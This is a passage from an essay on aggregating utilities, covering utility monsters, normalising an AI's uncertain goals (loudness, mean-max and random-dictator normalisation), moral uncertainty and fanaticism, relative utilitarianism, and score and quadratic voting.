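Shulman and Bostrom prefer a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. A utilitarian would consider this about 99.99% as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom think ordinary humans might also find it at least 90% as desirable as keeping everything, because digital minds could create astronomical wealth.

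That last figure depends on how human well-being changes with resources. In the example with 1,000 units, a 0.01% share would give each person 0.0001 units, which is more than the utilitarian sum allows but still almost nothing. If digital minds increased the total to 10 million units, the same share would give each person one unit, as much as they could have had before. But if well-being grows with the square root of resources, they would still have only a hundredth of the well-being that the whole 10 million units would bring them. To reach 90%, human well-being must level off as wealth grows, which is plausible for food and housing but less so for influence over the future. Shulman and Bostrom think such an agreement would be harder to keep than to describe, since digital minds might outnumber and outpace the humans it protects. They suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that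 would want to uphold it, but acknowledge that designing minds to consent raises its own ethical question.

A later forum post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that the paper seems to confuse one being outweighing us with many beings outweighing us together. The objection is fair, because Shulman and Bostrom define a super-beneficiary as an individual that converts resources into its own well-being more efficiently than any human, but the first route they list is rapid reproduction, which increases the number of individuals. Stroppa's ceiling prevents a single being from outweighing a thousand people, but it has no effect on a million digital minds with moderately good lives, because it applies to each of them separately. Shulman and Bostrom note that an exact copy of a mind might not be a new person. If a million copies count as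 one person, the ceiling applies to all of them together, so its effect depends on how we count individuals.

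## An AI unsure which of several goals is right

Nozick's monster at least gains something. But when an AI is unsure what people want, the terms in its sum are guesses, and a guess with large enough numbers can outweigh all the others even if it is false. Fallenstein and Stiennon imagine a very capable AI whose designers told it to do what people would have decided if they were smarter and had thought for longer. The AI has several hypotheses about what that is, each with its own utility function, and may have to act before it knows which is correct.

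### How probability and scale merge into loudness

Suppose the AI has two hypotheses, that people want paperclips and that people want staples. Each has a utility function u and a prior probability P, which is how likely the AI thinks the hypothesis is before gathering evidence. Let min and max be the lowest and highest values of u over all outcomes, and let scale be max − min. Then u = scale × n + min, where n is u rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

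The expected utility of a strategy is the sum, over the hypotheses, of the expected value of P × (scale × n + min). The P × min terms are the same whatever the AI does, so they can't affect its choice, and only the P × scale × n terms matter. Dividing them all by the total of P × scale doesn't change the ranking of strategies either. Each n now has a single multiplier, which Fallenstein and Stiennon call the loudness of the hypothesis:

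loudness = (P × scale) / (total of P × scale over all hypotheses)

The AI acts exactly as if every function ran from 0 to 1 and the loudnesses were its probabilities.

If each hypothesis now has a probability of 50%, but the paperclip function runs from 0 to 1 and the staple function from 0 to 1,000, the products are 0.5 and 500. Paperclips then have a loudness of 0.5/500.5, or about 0.001, and staples have about 0.999. The AI acts as if it were 99.9% sure that people want staples, even though it considers both hypotheses equally likely.

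The scale also affects whether the AI asks which goal is right. Suppose asking would tell it for certain, but would reduce whatever it then produces by 1%. With equal loudness, asking is worth 0.99 and guessing is worth 0.5, so it asks. With loudnesses of 0.001 and 0.999, guessing staples is worth 0.999, so it doesn't. A badly chosen scale can therefore remove the AI's reason to learn more. Fallenstein and Stiennon consider the chance to learn more a key difference between an uncertain agent and a divided society, where no further information could show which side is right.

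Even evidence that the AI gets without giving anything up may not help much. Evidence multiplies the ratio of two hypotheses' loudnesses by the same factor as the ratio of their probabilities. If the AI learns something 99 times as likely under the paperclip hypothesis as under the staple hypothesis, its probability for paperclips rises from 50% to 99%, but their loudness rises only to about 0.09. The AI therefore makes staples even though it is almost certain that people want paperclips.

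Fallenstein and Stiennon agree that people have intuitions about probabilities, but doubt that they always have them about scale. This weakens the objection that a designer should estimate the two separately because they mean different things. An AI can't infer the scale of another agent's goals from that agent's choices either. Fallenstein and Stiennon suggest choosing the loudnesses directly, which requires no more numbers than choosing probabilities. The choice is still arbitrary, though this method makes that easier to see.

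The same problem affects machines that learn from rewards. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) considers a reward that sums C × W over several moral theories, where C is the agent's credence (degree of belief) in a theory and W is how choiceworthy an action is under that theory. It proposes summing only the theories that share a scale and settling disagreements between the rest another way. *Accounting for Context* (2026) treats each credence as the share of a group that favours the theory, and leaves aside how to assign the values themselves.

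### How a credence of 1% can decide

Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, and average utilitarianism by the average. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines someone with 99% credence in the average view and 1% in the total view. This person can create either one individual with a utility of 2 or a thousand individuals with a utility of 1 each, in an otherwise empty universe. The first option has an expected value of 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 2 = 2, and the second has 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.99. The person therefore creates the thousand, despite being almost sure that this is worse. The two options differ by 998 on the total view and by 1 on the average view. Weighted by credence, these differences are 9.98 and 0.99, so the total view has a loudness of about 0.91.

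Armstrong then adds "exponential utilitarianism", a theory that nobody believes but that is easy to construct, and an option to create ten thousand people with a utility of 0.000001 each. The theory multiplies average utility by two to the power of the population. The new option's value under this theory is above 10³⁰⁰⁰, so a credence of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ percent in the theory is enough to decide the choice.

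Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, points out that a fixed exchange rate between total and average well-being might seem sensible for today's population but could fail if technology allowed a much larger one. Suppose we multiply the average by today's population, so that both terms are currently equal. With a thousand times as many people at the same average, the total term would be a thousand times as large as the average term. Eckersley concludes that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should treat some comparisons as uncertain instead of forcing every outcome into one ranking. When such a system is uncertain, it could wait, ask a person or choose at random, but Eckersley considers none of these ideal.

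### Comparing the best policy with a random one

Armstrong's first repair is to divide each utility function by how much an agent could achieve for that goal. Let u(best) be the expected utility of the best policy for the goal, where a policy is a complete plan of action, and let u(random) be the average over all available policies. Mean-max normalisation replaces u with

u / (u(best) − u(random))

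The reasoning is that an agent with only one goal has the job of moving the outcome from random to best, so the whole of that improvement should count equally for every goal. In the population example, the gap between random and best is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 on the average view and 1,000 − 501 = 499 on the total view. After each view's values are divided by its gap, the two options differ by 2 on both views. The person therefore creates one happy individual, because the average view has 99% credence and the total view has 1%.

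But the value of a random policy depends on how we count policies. Suppose the thousand people could wear any of nine colours of hat, which matters to neither theory. There are now ten options instead of two, and nine of them are good on the total view. The gap between the best option and a random choice therefore shrinks from 499 to 99.8 on the total view and grows from 0.5 to 0.9 on the average view. Creating the thousand instead of the one is now a gain of 10 on the total view and a loss of about 1.1 on the average view. At equal credences, the two views were tied before we counted the hats, but now the total view outweighs the average view by nine to one. Scaling every utility function from 0 to 1 avoids this, since duplicate options don't change the best or worst value. Another problem is that a random policy includes actions that would be senseless on every theory.

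A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested giving one dollar the same value under every goal instead, because most decisions concern small changes in how to use resources. A goal that has almost nothing to do with money would then get an enormous multiplier, so the commenter proposed using a small share of everything the agent owns instead of a dollar. Diminishing returns to money would create a further problem. Suppose spending x dollars on a goal is worth the logarithm of x, so that an extra dollar adds 1/x. Making that dollar worth 1 means multiplying the goal by x. Spending less on the goal then lowers its weight, which gives the agent a reason to spend still less, until the goal gets nothing. The commenter noticed this and withdrew the proposal for moral uncertainty, though not for machines that learn people's values.

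### Comparing the best policy with a randomly chosen goal's

Another suggestion in the same discussion was to choose a goal at random and use its best policy as the reference point. Armstrong develops this idea in *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, where the reference point is called the random dictator policy. It selects one goal, with probabilities equal to the agent's credences, and follows the best policy for that goal. Each utility function is then replaced with

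u / (u(best) − u(random dictator))

The agent uses this lottery only to set the scales. It then multiplies each rescaled function by its credence in that goal and maximises the sum. The number of hat colours no longer matters, because the best policy on the total view is still to create a thousand people in hats of some colour. The reference point also never includes an action that is bad for every goal.

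One commenter worried about compromises, because a random dictator never chooses an option that is everyone's second choice. Armstrong replied with an example of n equally likely goals. For each goal, its own favourite option is worth 1, any other goal's favourite is worth 0, and a single compromise option is worth 1/2. Under the lottery, each goal's expected value is 1/n, so the gap between that and its favourite is 1 − 1/n = (n − 1)/n. Dividing the credence of 1/n by this gap gives every goal a weight of 1/(n − 1). A favourite option therefore scores 1/(n − 1), and the compromise scores n/2 times as much, so the compromise wins whenever there are more than two goals. With five goals, a favourite scores 0.25 and the compromise scores 0.625.

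This answers the commenter, but it is no reason to prefer the method to others. All the goals in the example have the same weight, so adding up the original functions would also select the compromise. The method only makes a difference when the gaps are unequal, which is also when its faults appear.

### Counting likely goals twice

Suppose one goal has a credence of 90% and another 10%, and the best policy for each scores 1 on that goal and 0 on the other. The lottery scores 0.9 on the likely goal, so that goal's gap is 0.1 and its multiplier is 10. The unlikely goal has a gap of 0.9 and a multiplier of about 1.1. Multiplying by the credences gives weights of 9 and 0.11, a ratio of 81 to 1, although the agent considers the likely goal only nine times as likely as the other. The method squares the ratio between the credences of two opposed goals. At 9 to 1, the agent would sacrifice a tenth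 of the likely goal to fulfil the unlikely one completely, but at 81 to 1 it would refuse to sacrifice even a fiftieth.

If an AI considers ten goals equally likely and nine of them are slightly different versions of one goal, that goal has more influence than if it were listed once. Armstrong considers replacing each credence with its square root, but says the obvious fixes behave discontinuously when a credence approaches zero or two goals become alike. He isn't sure how serious the problem is.

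The method can also amplify a goal that is hardly ever at risk. If the best policies for all the other goals satisfy some goal almost perfectly, its gap might be 0.001 and its multiplier 1,000. If they satisfy it perfectly, the gap is zero and the multiplier is infinite, so the agent can choose only among policies that are perfect for that goal. Armstrong points out that this leaves many policies, including the best one for every other goal. But a minor goal could still rule out a compromise that isn't the best policy for any single goal.

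### The size of the universe

Wei Dai objected that this method depends too much on what the agent believes when it sets the scales. Suppose the gap for total utilitarianism would be 1 in a small universe and 1,000,000 in a large one, which has room for far more lives. If the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that the universe is large, the expected gap is about 10,000, so it divides total utilitarianism's utilities by that number. Another goal has a gap of 1 in either case. If the universe turns out to be large, total utilitarianism has 100 at stake against the other goal's 1, and the agent devotes nearly all its efforts to total utilitarianism. If the universe turns out to be small, total utilitarianism has only 0.0001 at stake, and the agent practically ignores it.

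Armstrong suggested setting the scale separately for each possible size. The gap is then 1 in both universes, and total utilitarianism has no more influence when trillions of lives depend on the choice than when a few do. But a total utilitarian thinks the agent should respond to the number of lives at stake. Armstrong also accepts that an agent has to set its scales once, at a particular time, because the gaps change as it learns more. Dai thinks there is something wrong with a procedure that the agent will almost certainly regret.

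### Theories that differ only in what is at stake

All of these methods except the dollar proposal set a theory's scale from the pattern of numbers it assigns to the options. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) call such methods structural and argue that they can discard real information. Their example is Sophie, who believes that her friends' welfare matters, say, three times as much as strangers' welfare. She then becomes convinced that everyone's welfare matters equally. She may have decided that friendship adds no value, so everyone counts for 1, or that she should regard everyone as a friend, so everyone counts for 3.

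These two views rank all options the same way and in the same proportions, so a structural method must give them the same scale. MacAskill and colleagues call the second an amplified version of the first and give several reasons for thinking the difference is real. Disappointment would be a fitting response to the first view, because Sophie's friends matter less than she thought, while a sense of new connection with strangers might be fitting for the second. On the second view, killing someone also wrongs them both by reducing welfare and by betraying a relationship. The difference matters in practice if Sophie is 80% confident in a non-utilitarian theory, because the remaining 20% should influence her more if it is in the amplified view.

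This argument is persuasive for Sophie, whose earlier beliefs supply a common measure, but it is less useful for an AI that begins with a list of utility functions and no history. For such cases, MacAskill and colleagues suggest dividing credence among versions of a theory at different scales, with very little for the absurd ones. Even that small credence may be too much. If a version that multiplies every value by a million gets 0.1% credence, it adds 1,000 to the theory's average scale, while the ordinary version adds about 1. To keep the absurd versions from dominating, credence has to fall faster than the multiplier rises.

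MacAskill and colleagues think a theory can dominate a decision even when its scale is right. They compare total utilitarianism with a view on which only people who already exist matter. The two views agree about the value of existing people, which gives them a natural common scale. MacAskill and colleagues expect at least 10 trillion future people. At a credence of 0.1% in total utilitarianism, those people count for as much as 10 billion existing ones, more than the roughly 7 billion alive when they wrote. They accept this result and compare it to the physicist Edward Teller's suggestion that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. Before anyone had done the calculations, that possibility would have dominated a decision about the test, but nobody would have concluded that the end of the world was less bad than it seemed.

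### Doug's lie

The same reasoning causes problems when a theory's stakes are infinite. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is 99% confident in utilitarianism, under which saving the lives has a value of 10 and the lie has a value of −0.01. He has 1% confidence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying whatever the consequences. If we represent this prohibition as a value of minus infinity, the expected value of lying is also minus infinity, and would be even if the 1% were one in a trillion. Letting a theory one barely believes decide a choice this way is called fanaticism.

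The philosopher Jacob Ross suggested either accepting this result or giving fanatical theories a zero or infinitely small credence. MacAskill and colleagues reject both. A credence of zero would mean that no evidence could ever change Doug's mind, not even a booming voice from God telling him that absolutism was true. Accepting the result would not settle what Doug should do, because he should also have some credence in a theory that absolutely forbids letting the ten people die, which gives both options an expected value of minus infinity. Since every option might also be infinitely right on some theory, the expected values become undefined and the method can't be used to choose between them.

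Their main response is that uncertainty about facts raises the same problem, as when someone gives a small chance to an infinitely good heaven that only churchgoers enter. They expect the best solution for factual uncertainty to work for moral uncertainty too, but admit that nobody has a fully satisfactory one. This is a fair defence of their method against its rivals, but it doesn't help someone who has to build an AI now.

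They also offer two solutions that are specific to morality. One is to treat absolutism as only ranking the options, without specifying how much worse lying is. A voting rule that awards points by rank can then combine absolutism with other theories, and under this rule Doug lies.

The other option is to choose a different common point for the two scales. The infinite gap arises if both theories agree about the value of saving a life. If they agree about the badness of a lie instead, saving a life is worth almost nothing on the absolutist theory and a great deal on the utilitarian one. Doug can divide his credence in utilitarianism between the version that matches absolutism on saving a life and the version that matches it on lying. By the figures in *Moral Uncertainty*, he should lie if his credence in the second version is at least about 0.01%, which is one ninety-ninth of his credence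 in absolutism. That seems the right decision, but a credence of 0.01% still determines it, because the calculation has moved the overwhelming weight to the side we prefer without limiting it.

### Swamping and what the agent would want

In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins (2025) distinguishes Doug's problem, in which infinite values make the calculation break down, from what he calls swamping. Swamping requires only very large values, and the calculation still works, but an unlikely theory determines the answer. Makins traces swamping to taking values straight from the moral theories, when decision theory normally uses the agent's own preferences.

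He gives the example of a lottery winner deciding whether to donate to a malaria charity or help close relatives. On an impartial theory with 40% credence, the charity is worth 1,000 and the family 10. On a family-centred theory with 60% credence, the charity is worth 40 and the family 60. The expected values are 424 for the charity and 40 for the family, so the charity wins. Makins would instead ask how much the winner would desire each option if each theory were true, and average those answers by credence. The winner might rate the charity at 80 and the family at 50 if the impartial theory were true, and at 20 and 90 if the family-centred theory were true. The family would then win by 74 to 44. The winner still takes the stakes into account, but the strength of their desires doesn't have to be proportional to each theory's numbers.

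An agent with extreme desires would still get extreme results, which Makins thinks is appropriate. He recognises that the remedy fails if judging an action right always produces an overriding desire to do it, because desires would then follow the theories again. A more common objection is that his approach lets people off too lightly, because they can avoid a demanding theory by not caring much about it. Makins replies that they may deserve moral criticism for this but aren't being irrational.

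His proposal fits people better than it fits the AI in Fallenstein and Stiennon's example. A lottery winner has interests to balance against morality, but an AI whose only purpose is to do what people want has no separate desires to consult. Its designers would have to specify how strongly it should respond to each hypothesis, and those strengths, combined with the probabilities, are the same loudnesses as before.

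### Mixtures with no weight near zero

Armstrong has also argued that the exact weights may not matter much. Suppose an AI maximises q × U₁ + (1 − q) × U₂, where U₁ measures how far someone's preferences are satisfied and U₂ measures how much pleasure they feel. At q = 5%, people are generally happy and get what they prefer unless it would make them unhappy. At 95%, they get whatever they prefer unless it would make them miserable. These futures could be very different, but Armstrong thinks both are acceptable. He sees a risk of disaster only when q is near 0%, where people are content but their choices count for nothing, or near 100%, where they get everything they choose but suffer constantly. He would therefore keep even weak values in the mixture.

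Dai asked why 5% should be far enough from zero. If lowering q from 100% to 5% halved U₁, and U₁ turned out to be the correct goal, the loss would be as bad as a 50% risk of human extinction. Armstrong admitted that his argument was loose, but replied that human values are too poorly defined for any single q to be correct, and that people mind losing one value entirely much more than they welcome having more of another.

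Whether a moderate weight protects a value depends on how that value increases with resources. If U₁ and U₂ both rise linearly with the resources spent on them, an AI dividing a fixed supply will spend everything on whichever has the larger weight, so pleasure gets nothing at q = 60%. If both rise with the square root of resources, pleasure gets 31% of the supply at q = 60% and 0.3% at q = 95%, which is enough for about 5% of the greatest possible pleasure. Armstrong suggests that a formula giving extra weight to whichever value is doing worst might be safer than a sum.

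The safe range is also meaningless until the utility functions' scales are fixed. If U₂ runs from 0 to 1,000 while U₁ runs from 0 to 1, a q of 95% gives preferences a loudness of only about 0.02. Armstrong usually assumes that every function runs from 0 to 1. This would help in a case described by one of his commenters. An AI has a thousand weak preferences that should each run from 0 to 1, but an error in one of them assigns paperclips a value of 1,000,000, which outweighs the other 999 preferences combined. Rescaling the faulty preference limits the paperclips' value to 1, but also shrinks that preference's correct values to a millionth of their proper size.

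## Scaling every person's preferences from 0 to 1

Rescaling functions to run from 0 to 1 is also the best-known way to combine the preferences of different people. Range normalisation replaces each person's utility function u with

n(x) = (u(x) − min u) / (max u − min u)

where min u and max u are the person's lowest and highest utilities over the option set. Multiplying u by a million multiplies both halves of the fraction by a million, so the scores stay the same and nobody gains by using larger units. Economists give the name relative utilitarianism to the view that the best outcome is the one with the highest total score. In terms of Harsanyi's theorem, it gives each person a weight of 1/(max u − min u).

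Under this rule, no one person's preferences can change the comparison between two outcomes by more than 1, so one person can't outweigh a large population, whether because of a misplaced decimal point or because they are a utility monster. Whether a dying child's preference to live can still outweigh preferences for four toys depends on which options are being considered.

### Where the equal weights come from

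The axioms behind relative utilitarianism are a response to Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow wanted a rule that turns any collection of individual rankings into a group ranking. He required that the group prefer one option to another whenever everyone does, and that no single person always get their way. He also required independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means the group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two. He proved that no rule can meet all these conditions when there are three or more options.

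In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) start from preferences over gambles and weaken Arrow's conditions. The main change lets the group's ranking reflect how strong people's preferences are. According to the quotation that opens their abstract, we can tell whether one person prefers x to y more strongly than another does only by seeing how both compare x and y with other options, which Arrow's independence condition rules out. Dhillon and Mertens show that the only rule satisfying the weaker axioms is to scale each person's utilities from 0 to 1 and add them up.

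A later proof by Peitler and Schlag shows more simply why the weights are equal. Harsanyi's argument did not determine w, the group's value for the outcome that is best for Ann and worst for Bob, or v, its value for the reverse outcome. Suppose these two outcomes are the only options, and the group prefers Ann's. Now let Ann and Bob exchange preferences. A rule that ignores people's names must still choose the same outcome, which Bob now wants. Next, exchange the labels of the two outcomes. A rule that ignores labels must now prefer the other outcome, but the two exchanges have restored the original situation, in which the group preferred Ann's. To avoid this contradiction, the group must be indifferent, so w and v are both 1/2.

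Most option sets don't contain such opposed outcomes, so Peitler and Schlag add imaginary ones and later remove them. They call an option comparable to a set of others if each person finds it exactly as good as some gamble over that set. The opposed outcomes are always comparable to the original options, because each person finds each of them exactly as good as either the best or the worst original option. Under one of their axioms, removing a comparable option doesn't change how the group ranks the rest, so the weights stay equal after the imaginary outcomes are removed.

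Peitler and Schlag also noticed that Arrow had assumed, without listing it as an axiom, that the group's ranking of two options doesn't depend on what else is available. They prove that one must weaken either this assumption or the independence condition. Weakening the assumption leads to scores that run from the worst to the best available option, while weakening independence leads to scores that run from the worst to the best of all possible options, including those that nobody can bring about today.

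Karni and Weymark derive relative utilitarianism by adding one axiom to Harsanyi's. It requires impartiality when two people have opposed preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent. Whether the axiom is objectionable depends on how strength is measured. Since it leads to relative utilitarianism, two preferences must count as equally strong when they cover the same fraction of each person's own range. Critics of the rule reject this assumption.

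### Five children and the fates missing from the list

Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, devised the example of the five kindergarten children to argue against Arrow's claim that a preference ordering completely describes a person's tastes. If Pearce knew only the children's rankings, he would side with the four against the fifth. He changes his mind when he learns that the four would each gain a toy and the fifth would lose her life, even though no child's ranking has changed.

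In another version, Pearce learns only about the children's attitudes. The four said they supposed the first option was better and asked to go back to playing, while the fifth said it would put her in a crisis from which she would probably never recover. Pearce would again lean towards the fifth child. He thinks a ranking captures little of what the options would be like for each person, and he wants to know about the experiences themselves.

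When there are only two options, range normalisation doesn't measure how much each child cares. It scores each child's preferred option 1 and the other 0, so the toys win by 4 to 1, as they would in a headcount.

Peitler and Schlag add four more options. In each, one of the first four children dies and everyone else gets 1,001 toys. Nobody proposes these options, but they could happen. Suppose each of the four children would accept a one in a million risk of dying in exchange for an extra toy. The cure, which leaves them without that toy, then scores 0.999999 for each of them. If we ignore any effect of toys on the fifth child's scores, the totals are as follows.

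| | Toys for four, fifth child dies | Cure for the fifth child | First child dies instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First child | 1 | 0.999999 | 0 |
| Each of the next three | 1 | 0.999999 | 1 |
| Fifth child | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 4.999996 | 4 |

The cure now easily outweighs the toys, and a death lowers the total by the same amount whichever child dies. With four children wanting toys, the toys would win only if each child would accept a risk of dying above 25% to get one more. If each would accept only a one-in-a-million risk, it would take the toys of more than a million children to outweigh the fifth child's life. People do accept risks of this size for small pleasures, and a rule that never allowed it would forbid most car journeys, so this result is less callous than it sounds.

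The axioms don't guarantee this result with only six options. Peitler and Schlag's proof for five people requires at least fourteen options, and they show that the axioms are too weak to imply the rule with fewer than eleven. Listing more possible outcomes for the children would fix this.

Each person's scale depends only on their best and worst options, so adding an option that everyone ranks somewhere in between doesn't change the other scores. This is an advantage over rules that measure how strongly a person prefers one option to another by counting the options they rank between the two. In a passage that Pearce quotes, Amartya Sen doubts such rules because many options can fall within a small difference in preference, while a large difference may contain none.

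However, new extremes can change the scores a great deal. If we add to the original two options a fate ten times as bad for the fifth child as dying, but no worse fates for the other four, her scale has to stretch down to that fate. Death then scores 0.9 and the cure still scores 1, so saving her life adds only 0.1 to the total, while the four toys still add 1 each. Imagining a terrible fate for someone therefore makes their ordinary interests count for less, and saving the child outscores the toys only when the list includes comparably bad fates for everyone.

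Peitler and Schlag recognise the danger in a related proposal by Yves Sprumont, in which the planner decides which options are relevant. A planner could then justify almost any decision by choosing the list to suit it. They think their axioms avoid this, because the list must contain either everything available or everything possible. But the axioms don't determine what counts as possible, and the same child gets different weights if the worst outcomes on the list are childhood illnesses than if the list includes torture.

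### Equal ranges and unequal lives

Pearce would object even if the list were complete, because the range from 0 to 1 may cover much more happiness and misery for one person than for another. He compares utility to temperature. Fahrenheit and Celsius are arbitrary scales, but thirty degrees Fahrenheit is a definite temperature, at which water freezes and vodka doesn't. He thinks a person's satisfaction with their life is definite in the same way, though much harder to communicate. Range normalisation is like reporting each town's temperature as a percentage of the distance between its coldest and hottest days, so 50% could be mild in one town and freezing in another.

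Scaling can amplify a weak preference as well as shrink a strong one. Pearce mentions the unlikely possibility that the fifth child is so deeply depressed that she hardly prefers life to death. If death is still the worst option on her list and life the best, the gap between them is 1, the same as for a child who desperately wants to live. Someone indifferent between all the options scores 0 for each and has no influence, but if that person develops even the faintest preference, the formula stretches it to the full range.

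Peitler and Schlag give an economic example in which scaling everyone's preferences to the same range reverses the usual advice. A monopolist sells the same product to two equally large groups. If it may charge them different prices, the price-sensitive group pays $20 and the other group pays $35. If it may not, everyone pays $30. Economists usually judge a ban on separate prices by consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they do pay. The ban reduces the surplus of the price-sensitive group from $10,000 to $2,500 and raises that of the other group from $61,250 to $80,000. The total rises by $11,250, so the standard advice is to impose the ban.

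Range normalisation compares each group's surplus with the most it could get, which is its surplus when the price equals the cost of production. Under the ban, the price-sensitive group's score falls from 0.25 to about 0.06 and the other group's rises from 0.25 to about 0.33, so the normalised total is lower. A dollar of surplus counts about six times as much when it goes to the price-sensitive group, because that group had less to gain from the product.

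Peitler and Schlag defend this by arguing that the winners could compensate the losers but usually don't, so the lower weight on the winners makes up for the missing payments. This argument is convincing if the winners would pay more because they are richer. But if the product is a medicine and they would pay more because they are sicker, the rule discounts their need for it.

### A wish about the number of stars

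A very strong preference about something remote can also distort the scores. Suppose a man and a woman have identical preferences about daily life, but she also cares intensely whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd. Over all possible outcomes, this wish takes up nine tenths of her range. The difference between her worst and best daily life is then only 0.1, while for him it is 1.

Although her wish is more intense, he is the utility monster of the pair. Nobody can change the number of stars, so the only decisions to make are about daily life, where he counts ten times as much as she does. If a holiday would move either of them three tenths of the way from their worst to their best daily life, it adds 0.3 to the total if he gets it and 0.03 if she does. Suppose they share 100 units of food, and x units are worth √x to each of them before scaling. Maximising the total gives him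 about 99 units and her about one, even though she is just as hungry, because she has a wish that has no effect on anyone.

The result would be different if someone could remove a star. Granting her wish would add 0.9 to the total, so it would be worth doing even if he lost almost nine tenths of everything that matters to him. She would then be something like a utility monster, but a limited one, because a loss of 0.01 each to a hundred men like him would outweigh her gain.

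Scaling over only the available options solves the problem as long as nobody can change the number of stars. Every available option then has the same number of them, so her wish drops out of the calculation and the two people count equally. But the same method gave the toys priority over the dying child. Avoiding that result required including options that nobody could choose, whereas here we need to exclude such options. I see nothing in the two lists that would tell us to include the deaths and leave out the stars unless we already knew whose preferences deserve more weight.

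A wish can also reduce the weight on a person's other desires when it is achievable but would take too many resources to be worth fulfilling. Suppose four people share 100 units of food, each valuing x units at √x, and one of them would also love a pet elephant, which requires 80 units of food and is worth 10 to her. Getting the elephant isn't worthwhile before or after rescaling, but the possibility raises the value of her best outcome. That outcome would otherwise be all the food, worth 10, but is now the elephant plus the remaining 20 units of food, worth about 14.5. Dividing by 14.5 instead of 10 reduces the weight on her food, so her share falls from 25 units to about 14, while the others get nearly 29 each.

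Leaving out options that the planner won't choose would restore her food, but the planner can't know which those are until the weights are fixed. Taken literally, the idea leaves only the option that the planner will choose. Each person's highest and lowest utilities are then the same, so the formula divides by zero.

We could instead fix the scales with a set of familiar outcomes, such as a good meal, a broken leg and a night without sleep. These would measure ordinary desires better than imaginary extremes do, since neither the stars nor the elephant would affect the value of food. The child's death could also score thousands of times as much as a toy. But this would remove the upper limit on each person's scores, which was the protection that made range normalisation attractive. If the woman cared about the stars a million times as much as about a broken leg, and someone could remove a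 star, her wish would outweigh almost a million people's broken legs.

### Why voters push their scores to 0 or 1

So far, we have assumed that everyone reports their preferences honestly. Score voting applies range normalisation to whatever people choose to report. Each voter gives every candidate a score from 0 to 1, and the candidate with the highest total wins.

Suppose the fruit-lover from the earlier example scores bananas at 1, strawberries at 0.7 and coconuts at 0. A neighbour scores strawberries at 1, bananas at 0.5 and coconuts at 0. They must buy one kind of fruit to share, and strawberries win by 1.7 to 1.5. If the fruit-lover lowers their strawberry score to 0, bananas win by 1.5 to 1. The neighbour can respond by lowering their banana score to 0, which makes the totals equal. The scores then contain no information about how much either of them would mind a compromise.

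In a large election that uses score voting, voters rarely benefit from giving moderate scores. A single voter's score matters only if two candidates are almost tied, and raising it by twice as much makes it about twice as likely to change the result. So if a slight change to a candidate's score helps the voter, moving it in the same direction all the way to 0 or 1 helps more. The best strategy is usually to give 1 to every candidate who is better than the result the voter expects, and 0 to the rest. This turns score voting into approval voting, in which people mark the candidates they find acceptable.

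A longer list of options protects the fifth child only if the other children report their scores honestly. Under approval voting, four selfish classmates could give the cure a score of 0 instead of 0.999999, and the toys would again win by 4 to 1.

Dishonesty does less damage in some settings. Sobel's *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism* analyses a game in which each person reports a utility function from a broad class and a planner uses relative utilitarianism to divide several goods among them. The game always has an equilibrium, meaning a set of reports where nobody could do better by changing only their own, that produces an allocation people could reach by trading in a market with equal incomes and honest preferences, subject to certain constraints. Under some conditions, every equilibrium in which nobody chooses their report at random produces such an allocation.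 People who misreport may therefore end up with close to equal purchasing power, which is a reasonable way to divide food and clothes. But equal incomes don't account for differences in overall need, so a sick person gets no more to spend than a healthy one.

Detecting lies would not remove the incentive completely. If a machine could read everyone's true preferences and apply the formula to them, the fruit-lover could still gain by learning to detest strawberries, because they would then truly score 0. The woman who wanted an elephant would get more food if she could stop wanting one. In politics, people might benefit from coming to regard every compromise as intolerable. This strategy is riskier than lying, since a person who has learned to hate strawberries will suffer more if the group buys them anyway. Even so, rewarding people for losing their moderate preferences seems worse than rewarding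 them for hiding those preferences.

### Putting a price on intensity

Quadratic voting discourages exaggeration by requiring more credits for each additional vote on the same issue. In the most common version, everyone gets the same number of credits to use across many issues, and casting v votes on one issue takes v² credits. With 100 credits, a person can cast ten votes on one issue or one vote on each of a hundred issues. The first vote on an issue takes 1 credit, the second takes another 3, and the tenth takes another 19.

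Suppose a voter cares about two issues in the ratio of 3 to 4, and a vote is equally likely to change the result on either. If every vote cost one credit, she would spend all 100 credits on the second issue, for the same reason that score voters go to extremes. With quadratic prices, she does best by buying six votes on the first issue and eight on the second, which cost 36 and 64 credits. Her votes are then in the same ratio as her concerns, and she has no reason to exaggerate either concern unless she expects her votes to matter more on one issue than the other.

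Multiplying the strength of all her concerns by a million would still leave her with six votes and eight votes, so this method removes arbitrary units just as range normalisation does. It also handles remote wishes better. If nobody can change the number of stars, the woman who cares about them can spend no credits on them and have as many for daily life as the man does. She chooses which wishes to spend credits on, whereas under range normalisation every wish takes up part of her scale from 0 to 1.

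Whether the dying child gets the cure still depends on what else is on the ballot. If the choice between the toys and the cure is the only issue, the four other children have no other use for their credits, so each buys ten votes for the toys, which win 40 to 10. If there are many other issues, the four may spend only one credit each on the toys and save the rest for what they care about more. The cure then wins 10 to 4. But if votes come in whole numbers, a person with 100 credits can cast at most ten times the smallest vote, even on a matter of life and death, so eleven children spending one credit each on toys would outvote the dying child.

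Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives tried quadratic voting in 2019, when they had more bills that needed money than they could fund. Each of the 41 members received 100 credits to spend on 107 bills, too few to cast even one vote on every bill. A bill on equal pay for equal work came first with 60 votes. Those could have come from thirty members who cast two votes each, using 120 credits in total, or from six members who spent all their credits on it, using 600. The legislators were able to produce a ranking with the system, but there was no independent measure of how much they cared about each bill to check the ranking against.

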